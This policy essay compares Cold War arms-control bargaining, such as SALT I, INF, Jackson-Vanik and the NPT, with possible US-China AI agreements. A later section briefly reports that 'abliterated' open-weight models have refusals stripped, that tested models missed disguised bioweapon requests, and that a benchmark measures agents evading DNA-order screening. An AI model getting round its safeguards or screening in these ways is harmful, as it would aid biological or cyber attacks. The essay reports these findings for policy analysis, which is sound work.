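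The documents from that week deal mostly with politics, and Yakovlev's memo hardly mentions SDI. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that only a major initiative could produce a treaty before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests on 26 February, and Yakovlev expected this to damage its image in Europe. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Politburo that they had to do something to compensate for the explosion.

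All these are reasons for Gorbachev to separate the issues, but they don't suggest that the package could have succeeded. The United States had refused to link the missiles to SDI, so a treaty was unlikely while he insisted on the link. Separation alone was not enough, since Gorbachev also had to make the concessions of April and July. The case is strong evidence that a government can rescue a deal both sides want by removing an issue that blocks it, but much weaker evidence that separation helps when one side dislikes the remaining deal, as China dislikes testing disclosure in the earlier example.

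Separating the issues also angered the Soviet military, which had accepted the elimination of intermediate missiles at Reykjavik only because the package limited SDI. Now it would lose the missiles without getting those limits. It was angrier still about losing the Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, though its real range was up to 600 according to internal papers. Gorbachev gave up all 239 of them at a meeting in April, after keeping Akhromeyev out of that part of the discussion. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called this a "state crime". Gorbachev was able to replace him in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. Putnam showed that a package can create domestic support for a deal. In this case separating the issues destroyed some of that support,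 and a leader with less power over his generals might have failed.

Gorbachev had hoped to sign a treaty in 1988 that would halve strategic weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the strategic arms treaty, START, in July 1991, after Reagan had left office. It did not include the limits on SDI that Gorbachev had demanded at Reykjavik. The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

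### The hotline and the rules for ships

Some of the most durable Cold War agreements did not limit weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes such confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. It counts the planned American-Chinese channel for AI incidents as one of these measures.

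During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963, two months before they signed the test ban, their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. The agreement did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Leaders used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and later governments replaced the equipment several times.

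The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for encounters on the high seas between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, which had been harassing one another. The United States had proposed talks in 1968 after several collisions and unsafe flights, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In a book reviewed by Air University, the naval historian David Winkler found that incidents became much rarer and less serious after the agreement. He credits its durability to the fact that naval attachés rather than diplomats handled complaints, and that the navies met every year to review them. These meetings continued through the invasion of Afghanistan and the tense early 1980s, and American and Russian officers eventually held a 40th, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

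The agreement had limits. It did not apply in disputed coastal waters, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea. Bogart (2018), reviewing a book on the subject, reports more than 300 incidents since 1972 between the United States and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. According to the Wilson Center, the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. That seems a fair description of its purpose. It made accidents less likely between navies that intended to keep competing, and both sides had reason to keep it however bad relations became.

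### Whether narrow agreements led to larger ones

In their letter of April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that agreement on one question would create confidence and make others easier to settle. They hoped to move on from a test ban to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments signed one in 1968, which gives their argument some support, although China had tested its first bomb in October 1964.

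Kimball and Boese conclude that the Partial Test Ban unexpectedly reduced public pressure for a comprehensive ban by ending the most visible and most hated part of the arms race. Many people had opposed nuclear tests because of fallout, including radioactive strontium in their food. Once the explosions moved underground, these people had much less reason to campaign, while the laboratories and military chiefs had more money and a promise of further tests.

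Public pressure had been strong for years before 1963 without producing a comprehensive ban, and Khrushchev had just refused to allow even one inspection. The nuclear powers had carried out 178 tests in 1962, many in the open air. Holding out for a comprehensive ban would have meant more fallout, with no assurance that the ban would ever be agreed.

The INF Treaty did not reduce the demand for cuts in strategic weapons, because the leaders wanted those for their own sake and the new inspections showed that verification was possible. But the separate deal reduced Gorbachev's leverage, since he could no longer offer the SS-20s in exchange for limits on SDI. The chemical weapons treaty is harder to interpret. The promise in Article IX kept the subject on the agenda, but the superpowers agreed to a ban only as the Cold War was ending, and might have done so without the promise.

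The prospects for an omitted issue therefore depend largely on who still wants it addressed after the first agreement. If most public concern about AI were about biological attacks, a successful biosecurity agreement could weaken support for limits on frontier development, much as the end of fallout weakened the campaign against nuclear testing. An incident hotline is less likely to weaken that support, because it would leave in place the dangers that worry people.

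## Arms control and other negotiations that tied issues together

The INF Treaty became possible once Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence. Fifteen years earlier, the United States had insisted on negotiating missile defence and offensive missiles together, and that package produced the first limits on the superpowers' strategic weapons.

### Missile defence and offensive missiles, 1971–72

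Limits on missiles and limits on interceptors depended on each other technically. Suppose a country wants 100 of its warheads to reach their targets if it has to retaliate. If its rival can shoot down 50, it needs 150, so it will refuse to freeze its missiles while the rival can build unlimited interceptors. The rival's interceptors can also protect its missile silos, so giving them up is dangerous if the first country keeps adding missiles that could destroy those silos.

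By 1970 the United States was planning SAFEGUARD, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system with up to 12 sites. The Soviet Union had a small system around Moscow and was rapidly adding missiles on land and in submarines. In December it proposed limiting ABMs first and leaving offensive weapons for later. The proposal divided American officials, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*. Some favoured it, arguing that once defences were limited, neither side would need more missiles to overcome them. The fact that each side's missile needs depended on the other's defences could therefore justify either settling defence first or settling both together.

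President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused, mainly to keep their leverage. The Soviet Union most wanted to stop SAFEGUARD. The United States had stopped adding missiles of its own, so without SAFEGUARD it would have had little to offer in exchange for a freeze on Soviet missiles. Even SAFEGUARD was losing value in the negotiations, because many in Congress did not want to pay for it.

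In January 1971 Kissinger secretly told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union also froze construction of new land-based missiles. He did not tell the secretary of state or the official American negotiators about the offer. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would agree on some offensive limits "together with" an ABM agreement. Kissinger had wanted the Soviet premier's letter to include the word "simultaneously", but Dobrynin assured him it was implied. The Soviet delegation then proposed to finish the ABM text before starting on the freeze, and to conclude the two together. The United States wanted to negotiate them in parallel.

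The negotiations took another year. Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two defensive sites. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

Kissinger told the press that the Soviet Union had made a concession by accepting the link. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, disagreed, writing in his memoirs that the Soviets had insisted on the link from the beginning and had only partly abandoned it in late 1970. If Smith was right, American firmness deserves less credit, and the package succeeded largely because both governments already believed the two subjects belonged together.

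The package was also hard to manage. According to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), Kissinger had not pressed to include submarine missiles in the 1971 understanding, and adding them took considerable further negotiation. The final terms allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine launchers and the United States 710, a difference that opponents in the Senate could easily attack. At the summit, Nixon and Kissinger proposed that neither side enlarge its missiles by more than 15 per cent. Smith's military adviser, who was in Helsinki, noticed that this would have halted the American Minuteman III programme.

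The negotiators did take two agreements out of the package, one to improve the hotline and one to prevent accidental war, since both could work without the missile limits. The United States had wanted to hold them back until the rest was ready, while the Soviet Union wanted to sign them separately. After the May announcement Kissinger began to give way, and the two governments signed both in September 1971, eight months before the summit.

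### How well the link held

The two halves of the package had different durations, so the United States tried to keep them linked with a warning. In May 1972, Smith formally stated that the United States could have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not agree on more complete offensive limits within five years. Five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States did not want to withdraw and stayed in the treaty.

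The technical link between offensive and defensive weapons outlasted the warning. When Russia ratified START II, a 1993 treaty on offensive weapons, it made its consent conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Russia had less reason to limit its missiles once the United States was free to build defences against them, so nobody needed to design a penalty for withdrawal.

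The treaty lasted thirty years, a long time for arms control, but the offensive half of the bargain was weak. It limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. Without limits on defence, the build-up might have been larger, though nobody can measure by how much. The package easily met the test of reaching agreement, but only partly met the test of placing substantial obligations on the parties.

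### Tying arms talks to Vietnam and the Middle East

Nixon and Kissinger also practised linkage on a much larger scale. Soon after taking office, Nixon wrote to his defence secretary that the Soviets could not expect cooperation in one area while exploiting tension elsewhere, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*. This was tactical linkage, since a missile freeze works equally well with or without a war in Vietnam.

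In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger gave Nixon talking points for his first meeting with Dobrynin in February 1969. One was that arms talks could not benefit both sides while major crises remained unresolved, above all in Vietnam and the Middle East. Dobrynin had already told the secretary of state that it would be unfortunate to link the subjects. Formal arms talks opened that November, though neither crisis had been settled.

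The administration kept pressing for help with North Vietnam. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, use declassified records to show that in October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces for nearly three weeks, hoping to alarm Moscow into putting pressure on Hanoi. The war continued. In 1970 the Soviet Union also linked issues, asking for progress on the Middle East, arms control and European security before it would agree to a summit. Kissinger later complained that "they were playing our game of 1969".

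In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam launched an offensive with Soviet weapons weeks before the Moscow summit. Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to cancel the summit unless the Soviet Union restrained its ally. Nixon sent Kissinger to Moscow in April and told him not to discuss anything else if the talks on Vietnam went badly. They did, but Kissinger discussed arms control anyway. On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States would mine Haiphong harbour and resume bombing Hanoi and Haiphong, and the Soviet leaders still went ahead with the summit. Neither government would give up the arms agreement over Vietnam.

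At the summit, the Soviet leaders spent an evening denouncing the war. Kissinger thought this was a performance meant for Hanoi. The Soviets offered to send a senior official to Hanoi, but Kissinger and Nixon doubted the visit would achieve much. On the Middle East, Kissinger wrote that the principles he discussed with the Soviet foreign minister only confirmed the deadlock.

Linkage may still have achieved something. The Soviet Union was eager to conclude talks on the status of Berlin, so Kissinger told the American ambassador to drag them out to support the American position on missiles. Both negotiations succeeded. The Soviet decision to receive Nixon after Haiphong also suggests that the prospect of arms control and trade discouraged Moscow from retaliating, even if it did not persuade Moscow to help. But several participants thought the American opening to China was the main reason Soviet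 leaders wanted a summit, and the evidence is not enough to separate its effect from that of linkage.

The policy had two weaknesses that bargaining theory would predict. Nixon wanted an arms agreement before the 1972 election, so withholding it would have hurt him as well as Brezhnev. He also asked for something the Soviet Union may not have been able to deliver. He told President de Gaulle that the Soviets supplied 85 per cent of North Vietnam's weapons, but a supplier cannot necessarily dictate when its client makes peace. A negotiator on AI risk who asks China to restrain a third country, or a private company abroad, could make the same mistake.

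### Trade and emigration

In August 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a heavy exit tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, most of them Jews going to Israel. Two months later it signed a trade agreement with the United States that Congress had to approve. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to withhold normal tariff rates and government credits from Communist countries that restricted emigration.

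The threat won concessions before it became law, and Freedman (1982) lists them in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*. The Soviet authorities first exempted people over 55 and reduced the tax for those who had worked for years. In March 1973, four days after the American treasury secretary visited Moscow, they let 44 graduates leave without paying, and a journalist with official connections soon reported that the tax would no longer apply. A Soviet visa official reportedly described the exemptions to Jewish activists as "a gesture toward a certain foreign power" that the Soviet Union wanted to trade with.

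Congress then added to its demands. Senator Adlai Stevenson III, angered by Soviet conduct in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, secured a limit of $300 million on credits to the Soviet Union and a ban on credits for producing its oil and gas. Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion in credits. Stevenson said that Congress would lift the limit only in return for concessions on the Middle East and arms control as well as emigration. President Ford signed the Jackson–Vanik amendment on 3 January 1975, and the Soviet Union repudiated the trade agreement that month.

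Freedman thinks that Soviet leaders could have accepted Jackson's terms, for which Kissinger had negotiated a formula, but not without the credits. On this reading, the deal failed because Congress demanded more while offering less. However, Freedman was writing without access to Soviet archives, and Soviet leaders had always denied in public that emigration was anyone else's business, a position that a formal American law made harder to maintain.

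| Year | Jewish emigrants | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,780 | Exit tax suspended, amendment before Congress |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress debates the amendment and the credit limit |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Amendment in force, trade agreement repudiated |
| 1979 | 51,320 | SALT II signed, Soviet Union seeking more trade |
| 1985 | 1,140 | Poor relations after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1986 | 914 | Relations improving, emigration rules tightened |
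| 1990 | 213,042 | Gorbachev seeking trade and credits |
| 1991 | 179,720 | Last year of the Soviet Union |

The figures for 1973 to 1975 come from *Soviet Emigration Highlights* and count visas to Israel. The 1975 figure covers only adults. JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* gives the figures for 1979 to 1986, and the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* gives the last two.

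The emigration figures do not show clearly whether the amendment worked. Emigration fell by 62 per cent between 1973 and 1975, but most of the drop came before Ford signed the law, and Freedman suggests that the 1973 war had made Israel a less attractive destination. Emigration then peaked in 1979 and collapsed in the 1980s while the amendment stayed the same. It seems to have followed what Soviet leaders hoped to get from the United States in general, including arms control, more closely than the law. By 1990 Gorbachev was also opening up the Soviet Union.

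West Germany is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same Soviet leaders over a similar minority but did not legally tie trade to emigration. The number of ethnic Germans allowed to leave rose from 341 in 1970 to 6,517 in 1974, dipped to 5,827 in 1975 and reached 9,791 in 1976. Soviet trade with West Germany grew nearly eightfold between 1970 and 1979. Linking trade to emigration informally, and delivering the trade, seems to have worked at least as steadily as linking them by law without delivering it. However, fewer people emigrated, and West Germany was also offering the Soviet Union a political settlement.

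A link written into law is also slow to undo. Congress kept Russia under the amendment until 2012, two decades after free emigration had resolved the original complaint. If Congress passed a law making chip sales to China depend on Chinese safety commitments, a president could more easily defend the condition as firm, but would find it harder to adjust the offer or honour it.

### SALT II and Afghanistan

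President Carter rejected linkage when he took office. He said in February 1977 that American support for human rights could be kept separate from arms talks, but *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, soon disputed this. Two years later, Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings on the two countries' strategic launchers. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote was never held.

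Shelving the SALT II treaty accomplished little as a penalty for the invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops stayed there until 1989, and both governments said they would respect the treaty's main limits anyway, as the United States did until 1986. Carter also had a domestic reason to shelve the treaty, since he was already struggling to find 67 votes for it in the Senate. The invasion gave doubtful senators a reason to oppose it that was unrelated to missile numbers.

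The annual naval meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement continued through the same crisis. They required no Senate vote, and neither navy had to trust the other's intentions. An agreement that needs legislators' approval can therefore still fail because of a dispute they care about, even if negotiators kept that dispute off the agenda.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the longest-lasting large package in arms control. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). It has three parts:

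- Non-proliferation: countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material.
- Peaceful use: all parties may develop civilian nuclear technology, and those that have it promise to help the others.
- Disarmament: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promise to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

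The promises differ in precision as well as substance. An inspector can check whether a country has diverted uranium, but it is hard to prove that a government has failed to pursue negotiations in good faith. The package gave countries without nuclear weapons something in return for a lasting disadvantage, and the great majority have kept their side. Many of them were also under an ally's nuclear protection or did not want a bomb, so the bargain does not deserve all the credit. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

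The treaty initially ran for 25 years. At the 1995 conference on its future, countries without nuclear weapons had leverage because they could have chosen a short extension and reconsidered later. They agreed instead to extend it indefinitely, as part of a package that also included stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The goals included a comprehensive test ban by 1996 and an early treaty to ban the production of material for bombs.

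The extension took effect at once, while the promises given for it depended on later negotiations. Governments finished the test ban text on time, but it has never entered into force. They have not begun sustained negotiations on bomb material. A UN conference on the Middle East zone has met since 2019 without Israel. The countries that gave the extension had delivered their side of the bargain first, and could not take it back without leaving a treaty that most of them valued. A fixed extension, renewable as the nuclear powers made progress, would have preserved the other countries' leverage at some risk to the treaty.

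The package now gives governments many grounds for blocking its reviews, because the review conferences work by consensus. The last three conferences all failed, in 2015 over the Middle East zone, in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in May 2026 over Iran. The United States wanted the 2026 final document to mention Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that when the conference president asked for agreement only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

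So unbundling came too late to save even a procedural point. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four drafts, and the last mostly repeated old commitments. He called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). But the treaty's legal obligations did not change. A package can keep binding its members long after they can no longer agree on anything new, as long as its basic duties do not need periodic renewal.

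New START, which capped American and Russian strategic weapons, did need renewal, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons. Each in some way tied the treaty to another issue. In 2020 the first Trump administration had tried to make an extension depend on wider limits, at first including China, and the treaty stayed in force only because President Biden extended it for five years without those conditions. By 2023 the positions had reversed. The United States offered to discuss nuclear arms separately from other disputes, but this required Russia's agreement, and Russia refused while the United States was arming Ukraine.

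### Rival priorities in the Conference on Disarmament

Many governments hoped that the Conference on Disarmament would produce a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference, a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiated the comprehensive test ban, decides everything by consensus, including each year's programme of work. Its members accepted a mandate to negotiate the ban in 1995, but they have had a committee to do so for only a few weeks, in 1998. The Conference has not concluded a treaty since 1996.

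For several years the obstacle was ordinary linkage. China wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in outer space, which the United States rejected, and other members wanted talks on nuclear disarmament. Each withheld consent to talks on one subject to obtain talks on another. This is the opposite of a package that creates gains, because members were trading consent to start talks and nobody was offering a concession on substance.

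The members broke that deadlock in May 2009 with a programme covering all the main subjects, but Pakistan then blocked them from carrying it out. It objected that a ban on future production of bomb material would leave India with a larger stock, and it wanted existing stocks included. Negotiating the ban separately could not have resolved this objection, because the objection was to the ban itself. The Conference's record since 2009 is therefore better evidence that one country with a veto can block a narrow deal it dislikes than that bundling fails, although critics often cite the Conference as proof that it does.

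Governments that lost patience with the Conference negotiated bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside it, and they adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote of the UN General Assembly in 2013. This avoided the veto, but several major military powers did not join the resulting agreements. Such gaps in membership would matter less for a rule on screening DNA orders, where each additional country helps, than for a limit on frontier AI development that omitted the United States or China.

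### The law of the sea

Between 1973 and 1982, governments negotiated rules for almost every use of the ocean as one package, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Coastal states gained control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, naval powers secured passage through straits, and developing countries obtained an international authority to manage mining on the deep seabed. The convention allows no reservations, so a country cannot join it and leave out the parts it dislikes.

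The United States disliked the mining rules, which limited production, obliged companies to transfer technology and gave the authority its own mining enterprise. President Reagan refused to accept them, and in April 1982 the United States was one of four countries that voted against the text, with 130 in favour. Ernst Haas complained that the package held together issues with little in common but water. His complaint fits this episode fairly well, since the mining rules kept the United States, a major naval power, out of a navigation agreement it had worked hard to get.

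The package also let states benefit without joining. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea as existing international law. The United States could thus get most of what it wanted without accepting the mining rules. An access-for-restraint bargain on AI would have the same flaw if states outside it could still obtain the computing power or models promised to members.

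In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules, dropping the production limits and compulsory technology transfer and effectively guaranteeing the United States a seat on the authority's main council if it joined. Germany, Japan, Britain and France all became members within a few years. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never voted on the convention, and in 2012 enough senators declared their opposition to defeat it. By then some objected to any international authority over the seabed. The revision made the package acceptable to most industrial countries, but it came twelve years after the United States had refused to join, and by then the refusal had supporters at home.

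### Related and unrelated issues

One possible lesson is that governments should link issues that depend on each other technically and keep unrelated ones apart. The ABM Treaty and SALT I fit that advice, as does the United States' failure to obtain Soviet help in Vietnam. Technical dependence also helps to enforce a bargain, because a government that loses one half has less reason to keep the other. Russia, for example, abandoned START II in 2002 after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Emigration did not affect the value of trade in this way, so that link depended entirely on the United States continuing to offer trade benefits and the Soviet Union continuing to want them.

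Yet Reykjavik involved the same two subjects as the 1972 package, and linking them prevented agreement. The physics had changed little. Both governments were willing to limit missile defence in 1972, but Reagan was not in 1986. When two issues depend on each other, negotiators have a reason to settle them together, but that does not create terms both sides would accept if one side rejects half of the package.

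Linking unrelated issues also sometimes worked. The Soviet Union stopped collecting the exit tax when it hoped for trade, and it reached agreements on both Berlin and missiles. The American demand over the exit tax was specific, within Soviet power to grant, and easy to verify, while the demand over Vietnam was none of these.

These cases are too few to yield a success rate. Most of the trades involved the same two governments, several took place within three years of one another, and the opening to China affected nearly all of those. Much of the evidence also comes from Nixon, Kissinger and Smith, who disagreed about who had conceded what and had reputations to protect. If Smith was right that the missile package reflected a belief both governments shared rather than American leverage, it no longer counts as the best example of successful pressure. The cases give reason to ask whether both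 sides accept a technical link between the issues, whether each can deliver what the other demands, and whether either could get the benefits without the package, but they can't show how much weight each answer should carry when the subject is AI.

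## How far biosecurity, nuclear command and model evaluation can be separated

Governments found it hard to negotiate over missile defence and offensive missiles separately because each side's need for missiles depended on the other's defences. Some AI issues depend on each other in a similar way, while others have little connection. A government can promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to people without any agreement on synthetic DNA. Biosecurity is harder to separate from model evaluation, because governments have to test a chatbot to find out whether it would help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

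Four questions help show whether an issue could have its own negotiations, or track. Do the rivals want the same outcome, so that neither needs a concession on another issue in return? Can each government check that the other is complying? What secrets would cooperation expose? Would the agreement still work if talks on the other issues failed? Nuclear command and biosecurity each have two rows in the table because the answers differ between their parts.

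| Possible track | Do rivals want the same outcome? | Can they check compliance? | What would cooperation expose? | Does it depend on another track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to leave launch decisions to people | Yes | Hardly | Very little | No |
| Limits on AI advice to commanders | Partly | Hardly | Weaknesses in warning and command systems | Yes, on evaluation |
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Fairly well | Very little | Not at first |
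| Safeguards inside AI models | Yes on terrorism, less so on open release | Yes, but mostly after release | Ways to defeat the safeguards | Yes, on evaluation |
| Model evaluation | For some dangers | Only with good access to the models | Test questions, methods and unreleased models | No, but others depend on it |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The pledge not to let software launch a missile is the easiest of these to separate. Governments own the weapons and the command systems, so they can keep the pledge without regulating an industry, and no company loses a market. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle in November 2024. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that American law also calls for a human in the loop, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025.

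State ownership of nuclear command systems is incomplete. *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, from the scientists' disarmament organisation Pugwash, describes governments as dependent on private AI systems whose makers often know little about nuclear issues. A government may therefore not fully understand the software it has promised to keep under control.

States also give up little by making the pledge, because it doesn't restrict most military uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) describes the 2024 statement as a response to the fear that leaders would let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. The statement doesn't limit what information or advice a machine may give those leaders.

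Suppose an AI system watches satellite data for missile attacks. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, about 99 in 100 alarms will be false. A president who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate", and has ten minutes to respond, may believe the alarm anyway. The country would still have kept its pledge, because a person would have made the decision.

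A stronger commitment would have to specify which data AI may interpret, whether it may recommend a response, and how much time people must have to check its conclusions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still calling for criteria on how and when to keep humans in the loop (CNAS 2025). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. It also suggests talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

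These measures would be much harder to negotiate than the pledge. An audit of a warning system could reveal what the system fails to detect, which would help anyone planning a first strike. No outside inspector could confirm that a general gives the software's advice only limited weight. Judging whether a warning tool is reliable enough to use is also a form of model evaluation, so a nuclear command agreement that included these measures would no longer be separate from that issue.

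Perry World House is more hopeful, and has started a project on AI and nuclear weapons because it thinks the overlap may offer more room for agreement than other AI issues or other nuclear ones. It doubts that anyone can adapt the treaties of the superpower era to three nuclear peers, but thinks concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation. It also rejects the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, arguing that the risk depends on how quickly armed forces adopt the technology, which they do slowly. It adds that some testing practices are public because of AI's commercial origins, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

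The proposal picks out the small area where the two subjects overlap, without linking them in the bargaining sense. That seems sensible, but there is little evidence that the area is promising. Governments have so far disavowed the use of AI that they found easiest to disavow, and Perry World House notes that they have made no formal commitment even on that. Public testing standards would also help less with a warning system than with a commercial chatbot, because the warning system has to interpret secret data.

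### DNA orders and safeguards inside models

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both DNA order screening and safeguards inside AI models among its biosecurity priorities, but screening is much easier to separate from other AI issues.

Companies can screen DNA orders without access to AI models or disclosures from AI developers. Governments could check compliance by placing test orders to see whether companies refuse them. The United States and China both have reason to keep pathogens away from terrorists. Screening works best when many countries take part, because a buyer turned away in one country can try another. But it can begin even if talks on frontier AI collapse.

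However, screening of DNA orders may not stay independent of AI models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, measures their ability to evade this screening, among other skills, and recommends that developers restrict that ability across the board. If models become good at evasion, the companies that screen orders will need to know, and model evaluators are most likely to find out. An agreement on DNA orders could therefore start alone and later rely on test results from the model evaluation track.

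Safeguards inside models depend on evaluation from the start. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but frontier models missed many disguised threats when *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act. Agents sometimes did better when they could reason about the biology of a request instead of relying on a superficial filter. Stricter refusals also obstruct legitimate researchers, and the paper argues that the acceptable balance depends on human values and on who has access to the model. Two governments that want to prevent biological attacks could therefore still disagree about how much interference with medical research to accept.

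The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are altered to remove their refusals. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, whereas a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model.

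Removing dangerous material from the training data helps only partly. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), testers got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its training data excluded sequences relevant to biosafety. The review also describes "weight locking", which makes it harder to retrain an open genomic model to recover restricted knowledge about viruses. A rule on either safeguard has to apply before the developer publishes the model.

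China's open models show why this timing matters. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined only the cyber abilities of a later version, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and its developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

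Governments can thus test a rival's public model without much cooperation, but by then it may be too late to act on the result. To prevent a dangerous release, other governments would need China to test models beforehand and hold some back. That would hurt companies such as Moonshot, which distribute their models openly, so a shared fear of bioterrorism does not guarantee agreement on this part of biosecurity. American negotiators might have to offer something in return, though they probably would not have to for DNA screening.

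### Why evaluation is useful to every track and hard to share

Model evaluation can show whether a biological safeguard works, whether a warning tool is reliable, and which models a limit on frontier development should cover. It would be the obvious issue to negotiate first if sharing evaluations were safe.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) covers four proposed areas of cooperation: evaluation, shared infrastructure, common protocols, and methods for verifying claims about AI systems. For each area, Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluation. They based this ranking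 on technical reasoning and historical examples, and did not weigh the risks of cooperation against its benefits.

A test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. Good testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, and those methods work outside the test too. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in evaluations and also greatly improves performance on many ordinary tasks. A test also provides a score to aim for. A state that trained a hundred versions of a model to attack computer networks could use a rival's test to find the best one, train a hundred variants of it, and repeat.

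Some model evaluations contain dangerous information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, notes that evaluations may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons. It recommends telling the public how testers built and checked such a dataset without releasing the contents, and giving more detail to trusted bodies and the model's developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes similar levels of disclosure for biology in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

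These arrangements suit governments that already trust each other. ISED cites the members of an international network of government AI institutes as an example of trustworthy recipients, and China is not a member.

Verification is easier to share because it can confirm a claim without discovering anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that everyone knew in advance what the others could see. Inspectors might similarly confirm how much computing power a training run used without learning what the model can do. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its security, and a government that helped design the verification equipment could plant a hidden flaw that let it cheat. Developing the equipment openly and rewarding people who find flaws would reduce the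 second risk.

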